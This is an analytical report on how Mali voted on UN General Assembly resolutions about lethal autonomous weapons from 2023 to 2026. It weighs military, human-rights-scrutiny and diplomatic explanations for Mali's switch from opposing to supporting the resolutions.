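Mali received its first Bayraktar TB2 drones from Türkiye in December 2022 and has used them heavily against insurgents in the north and centre. Air strikes, reportedly by drones, hit Kidal on 7 November 2023, six days after the committee vote, and separatists said children were among the dead. According to Amnesty International, two drone strikes on the village of Amasrakad in the Gao region killed at least 13 civilians, including seven children, in March 2024. Mali's government depended on such weapons and faced accusations over how it used them, so it had some reason to dislike any move towards new rules.

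However, the TB2 is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. Software can handle take-off, landing and the route, but a crew on the ground watches the camera feed, chooses the target, marks it with a laser and releases the missile. Even the treaty that campaigners wanted would therefore not have restricted the TB2. Mali's diplomats may have worried that talks would eventually extend to ordinary drones, but there is no record that they raised this.

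Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Morocco, Poland, Togo and Ukraine had all acquired the same drone, the TB2, by the end of 2023, and all voted for the resolution. Niger, which had also bought it, abstained. Türkiye, which makes the TB2 and had a much larger stake in the subject than Mali, also abstained, which suggests that countries did not need to vote no to protect their drones.

A wish to avoid scrutiny is a more convincing version of the military explanation. In May 2023 the UN human rights office reported that Malian troops and foreign military personnel had killed at least 500 people in the village of Moura in 2022. Mali's government rejected the report. The dispute gave Mali a reason of its own to oppose the paragraph on the Human Rights Council, and perhaps the one inviting the views of civil society. A wish to avoid scrutiny explains much less about why Mali opposed the paragraphs on conferences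 and on the next session's agenda. Mali's acceptance of civil society observers in the ammunition process on the same day also counts against this explanation.

Evidence that Mali wanted AI weapons is thin. *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023), a report by the Japanese news agency JIJI Press published in Arab News, stated that all four opponents were "actively looking to use AI for military purposes", but it named no Malian programme, purchase or budget. Mali is absent from Human Rights Watch's list of heavy investors, but this proves little because the list also leaves out Russia, which certainly has such programmes. A state can also pursue military AI while supporting the resolution, as the United States did.

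The more advanced drones now flying over Mali are mostly Russian, and they arrived too late to explain the vote. The Straits Times' *Russia's Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase* (2026) reports that Conflict Insights Group, an American research organisation, identified at least ten strikes since April 2026 in which Africa Corps paired a surveillance drone with the Lancet, a drone that destroys itself on impact. In at least one case, a Lancet almost certainly targeted a vehicle carrying civilians. After April, recorded air strikes in Mali by all forces rose from just under seven a week to nearly 16, and deaths rose from just under 25 a week to more than 60.

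The Lancet is closer to a lethal autonomous weapon than the TB2 is, since its manufacturer has advertised it as able to find and hit targets autonomously. But the analysis does not indicate that the Lancets in Mali chose their own targets. L'Aube mentions Russian training of Mali's own forces on reconnaissance drones and in electronic warfare, neither of which requires a weapon that selects targets by itself.

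## How Mali voted on autonomous weapons from 2024 to 2026

Mali opposed resolution 78/241 but voted for its successor, resolution 79/62, just under a year later, although the new text asked for more. Mali also did not oppose the 2025 text. The table gives the plenary votes, with results in the order yes, no, abstain.

| Resolution | Mali | Niger | Burkina Faso | Russia | Belarus | India | Result |
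|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241, 22 December 2023 | No | Abstain | Yes | No | No | No | 152–4–11 |
| 79/62, 2 December 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Abstain | 166–3–15 |
| 80/57, 1 December 2025 | Yes or absent | Yes or absent | Yes or absent | No | No | Yes or absent | 164–6–7 |

The 2025 entries for Mali, its two allies and India are uncertain because their source, the United Nations press summary *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, names only the states that opposed or abstained. These four are on neither list. Of the 180 states on neither list, 164 voted yes and 16 did not vote, so Mali very probably voted yes.

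No roll call has been found that shows how Mali voted in autumn 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* most likely refers to that year's First Committee vote, since the number matches no earlier total. Mali was probably among the 163, judging only by the size of the majority.

### The 2024 resolution

Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) describes Resolution 79/62 as creating a new forum under UN auspices. Russia and India had warned about this step in 2023. The forum took the form of informal consultations in New York in 2025, open to all states. The General Assembly also affirmed in the resolution's preamble that human rights law and international criminal law apply to autonomous weapons, which a government accused of abuses might not have welcomed.

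Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no. Four of the fifteen states that had opposed the 2023 resolution or abstained on it now voted yes: Mali, Niger, Madagascar and the United Arab Emirates. India switched from voting no to abstaining, even though the text now provided for the second set of talks it had objected to.

Other states moved the opposite way. In the UN General Assembly roll call, eight states abstained that had not done so in 2023: Estonia, Fiji, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania and Ukraine. Ukraine and the five countries on NATO's eastern flank may have worried about limits on weapons they could need against Russia. Mali's new vote was much less distinctive than its 2023 vote, because all 51 African states that voted were in favour.

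The First Committee had approved the draft by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, after separate votes on 19 paragraphs. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the committee, lists the totals in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024). Five consecutive operative paragraphs, probably the ones setting up the New York talks, drew 18 to 20 abstentions each, compared with 8 to 12 for the other four operative paragraphs put to a vote.

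These totals do not identify the voters, so Mali may still have disliked parts of the text. One preambular paragraph drew five votes against in both the committee and the plenary, but only three states opposed the whole text each time, so at least two states voted against the paragraph without opposing the resolution. Mali could have been one of them. In 2023 it joined four other states in opposing the paragraph on the Human Rights Council.

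Reaching Critical Will does not list Mali among the delegations that explained their votes on the 2024 draft. It doesn't list Russia either, which is more surprising because Russia and Israel had requested the votes. If a Malian diplomat copied the list of votes that Russia read out in 2023, there may have been no such list to copy in 2024. Russia could still have circulated its position privately or addressed the draft in a broader speech.

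### The 2025 resolution

The third text was in some ways weaker than the earlier ones. The May 2025 consultations had drawn 96 states, according to Stop Killer Robots, but the new draft did not mandate further consultations. It only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", without specifying where or how. Its main request was for the CCW to finish the elements of an instrument. Introducing the draft, Austria welcomed the progress of the expert group in Geneva but said that a legal framework with clear red lines remained a priority.

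Russia and Belarus voted against this text in the plenary, although it should have been easier to accept for a state whose real objection was to moving the subject out of Geneva. The other opponents were Burundi, Israel, North Korea and the United States. Israel had abstained on the first two resolutions, while Burundi and the United States had voted for both. Burundi was the only African state to vote no, as Mali had been two years earlier.

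The American change also made a no vote harder to interpret. In 2023, a small African state that voted no joined a group that included Russia but no Western country, and by 2025 that group also included the United States.

There were eleven paragraph votes this time. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) shows that no paragraph drew more than five votes against in the plenary, where six states voted against the whole resolution. The votes against individual paragraphs could all have come from those six. Fourteen states abstained on the operative paragraph about the CCW's work, and the totals do not rule out Mali being one of them.

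Mali again gave no explanation in committee. Russia spoke on the draft this time, and Mali still did not vote against it in the plenary, which suggests that its 2024 vote was not just a lapse that occurred because Russia had made no statement. But Mali had not begun campaigning for the cause. Austria had 30 co-sponsors, including Cabo Verde and Sierra Leone but none of the three Sahel allies.

### The talks in New York and Geneva

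There is no known record of a statement by Mali at the May 2025 consultations. Mali may still have attended, since half the UN's members did and a state could attend without speaking.

The 2026 Geneva talks are no more informative about Mali. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed in September on a text defining these weapons. The CCW has roughly that many members and decides by consensus, so the figure probably counts every party to the treaty. Mali is a party, but it could have joined the consensus simply by not objecting.

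The CCW's Seventh Review Conference followed in November. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reported that Secretary-General António Guterres had urged more than 120 states to move towards negotiating a binding instrument. They did not go that far. The conference ended without a firm commitment to rein in the weapons, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* named Israel, Russia and the United States as opponents of the aim to regulate the weapons by 2028. None of this coverage attributes a position to Mali.

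### Mali's votes on related subjects

Mali's change of vote in 2024 looks less isolated next to its votes on space. Britain regularly sponsors a resolution, opposed by Russia, on norms of responsible behaviour in space. Mali voted against it in December 2023. In November 2024, the committee approved that year's version by 166 votes to 8, with 5 abstentions. Mali neither voted against it nor abstained, so it either voted yes or was absent.

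A country could oppose the space text for reasons other than loyalty to Russia. In United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025), a transcript of a later debate, Cuba objected that voluntary norms make a binding treaty less of a priority. Mali may have agreed in 2023, but it would then have had to change its mind on two unrelated subjects within the same year.

Mali still voted with Russia on other issues. The United Nations press summary of the 2024 plenary votes lists it among nine opponents of a text adopted with 161 votes in favour. The totals show that this was the annual resolution on the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Russia and Syria had requested votes. The nine did not include Burkina Faso or Belarus, which is usually a more reliable partner for Russia than Mali. On 17 December, two weeks after supporting resolution 79/62, Mali also voted with Russia against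 the resolution on human rights in occupied Ukraine.

Two more texts on artificial intelligence came before the Assembly in 2025. One dealt with military AI in general and set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, as the Netherlands explained to the committee in a United Nations transcript. The plenary adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Russia voted no and Belarus abstained, while Mali did neither, so it voted yes or was absent. The United States also voted no. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation feared a system of centralised global control over a critical technology. (An earlier resolution on military AI had passed in 2024 with two votes against and five abstentions in the plenary, but Reaching Critical Will gives no votes by country.)

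The other text demanded that humans keep control of the command systems for nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Most of the opponents, including Russia, were nuclear-armed states with an obvious interest in rejecting it. Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted no, although they have no nuclear weapons. Both have close ties to Russia and may have voted no as a favour to it, but this is far from certain because France, Britain and the United States also opposed the text.

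Mali did not join them. But 44 states abstained and 22 did not vote, so a yes vote from Mali is a much less safe assumption here than in the votes on autonomous weapons or military AI.

### Why Mali's vote changed

Changes in the text do not explain the 2024 switch well. If Mali had objected to a UN role, extra meetings or a second forum, it would have found more to object to in resolution 79/62. The first resolution had produced only a report, so Mali may have found it less threatening than expected, though that would have been easy to foresee in 2023, when the draft asked for little else.

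The votes on space and autonomous weapons fit better with a change in how Mali's UN mission handled minor disarmament subjects. The foreign ministry may have sent new instructions, or a different diplomat may have taken over the committee work. Either could explain why Mali changed its position on these two texts while still opposing the ones on chemical weapons and Ukraine, where Russia's interests were more direct and instructions from Bamako more likely. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

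The three governments in the Alliance of Sahel States first voted the same way on autonomous weapons in December 2024, five months after signing their confederation treaty. The timing is consistent with coordination, but they hardly needed to coordinate to vote as every other African state did. Burkina Faso also did not join Mali in opposing the chemical weapons text, so the confederation had not produced a common line on disarmament.

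The record best supports the view that Mali's 2023 vote reflected no settled policy. A government with a considered objection to UN work on autonomous weapons would probably not have supported a more ambitious resolution a year later without comment, while two of its fellow opponents remained opposed. Mali also gave up its position while it depended on Russia as much as before, which is easier to understand if nobody in Bamako had cared much about that position.

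Governments can change considered policies, and Mali's silence is weak evidence because it did not explain its other votes on these drafts either. The country-by-country results of the 2024 paragraph votes would be a better test. If Mali abstained on the New York consultations or again opposed a reference to the Human Rights Council, it probably kept some of its earlier objections but no longer thought they justified voting against the whole text. Yes votes on all 19 paragraphs would make it less likely that Mali ever held those objections.
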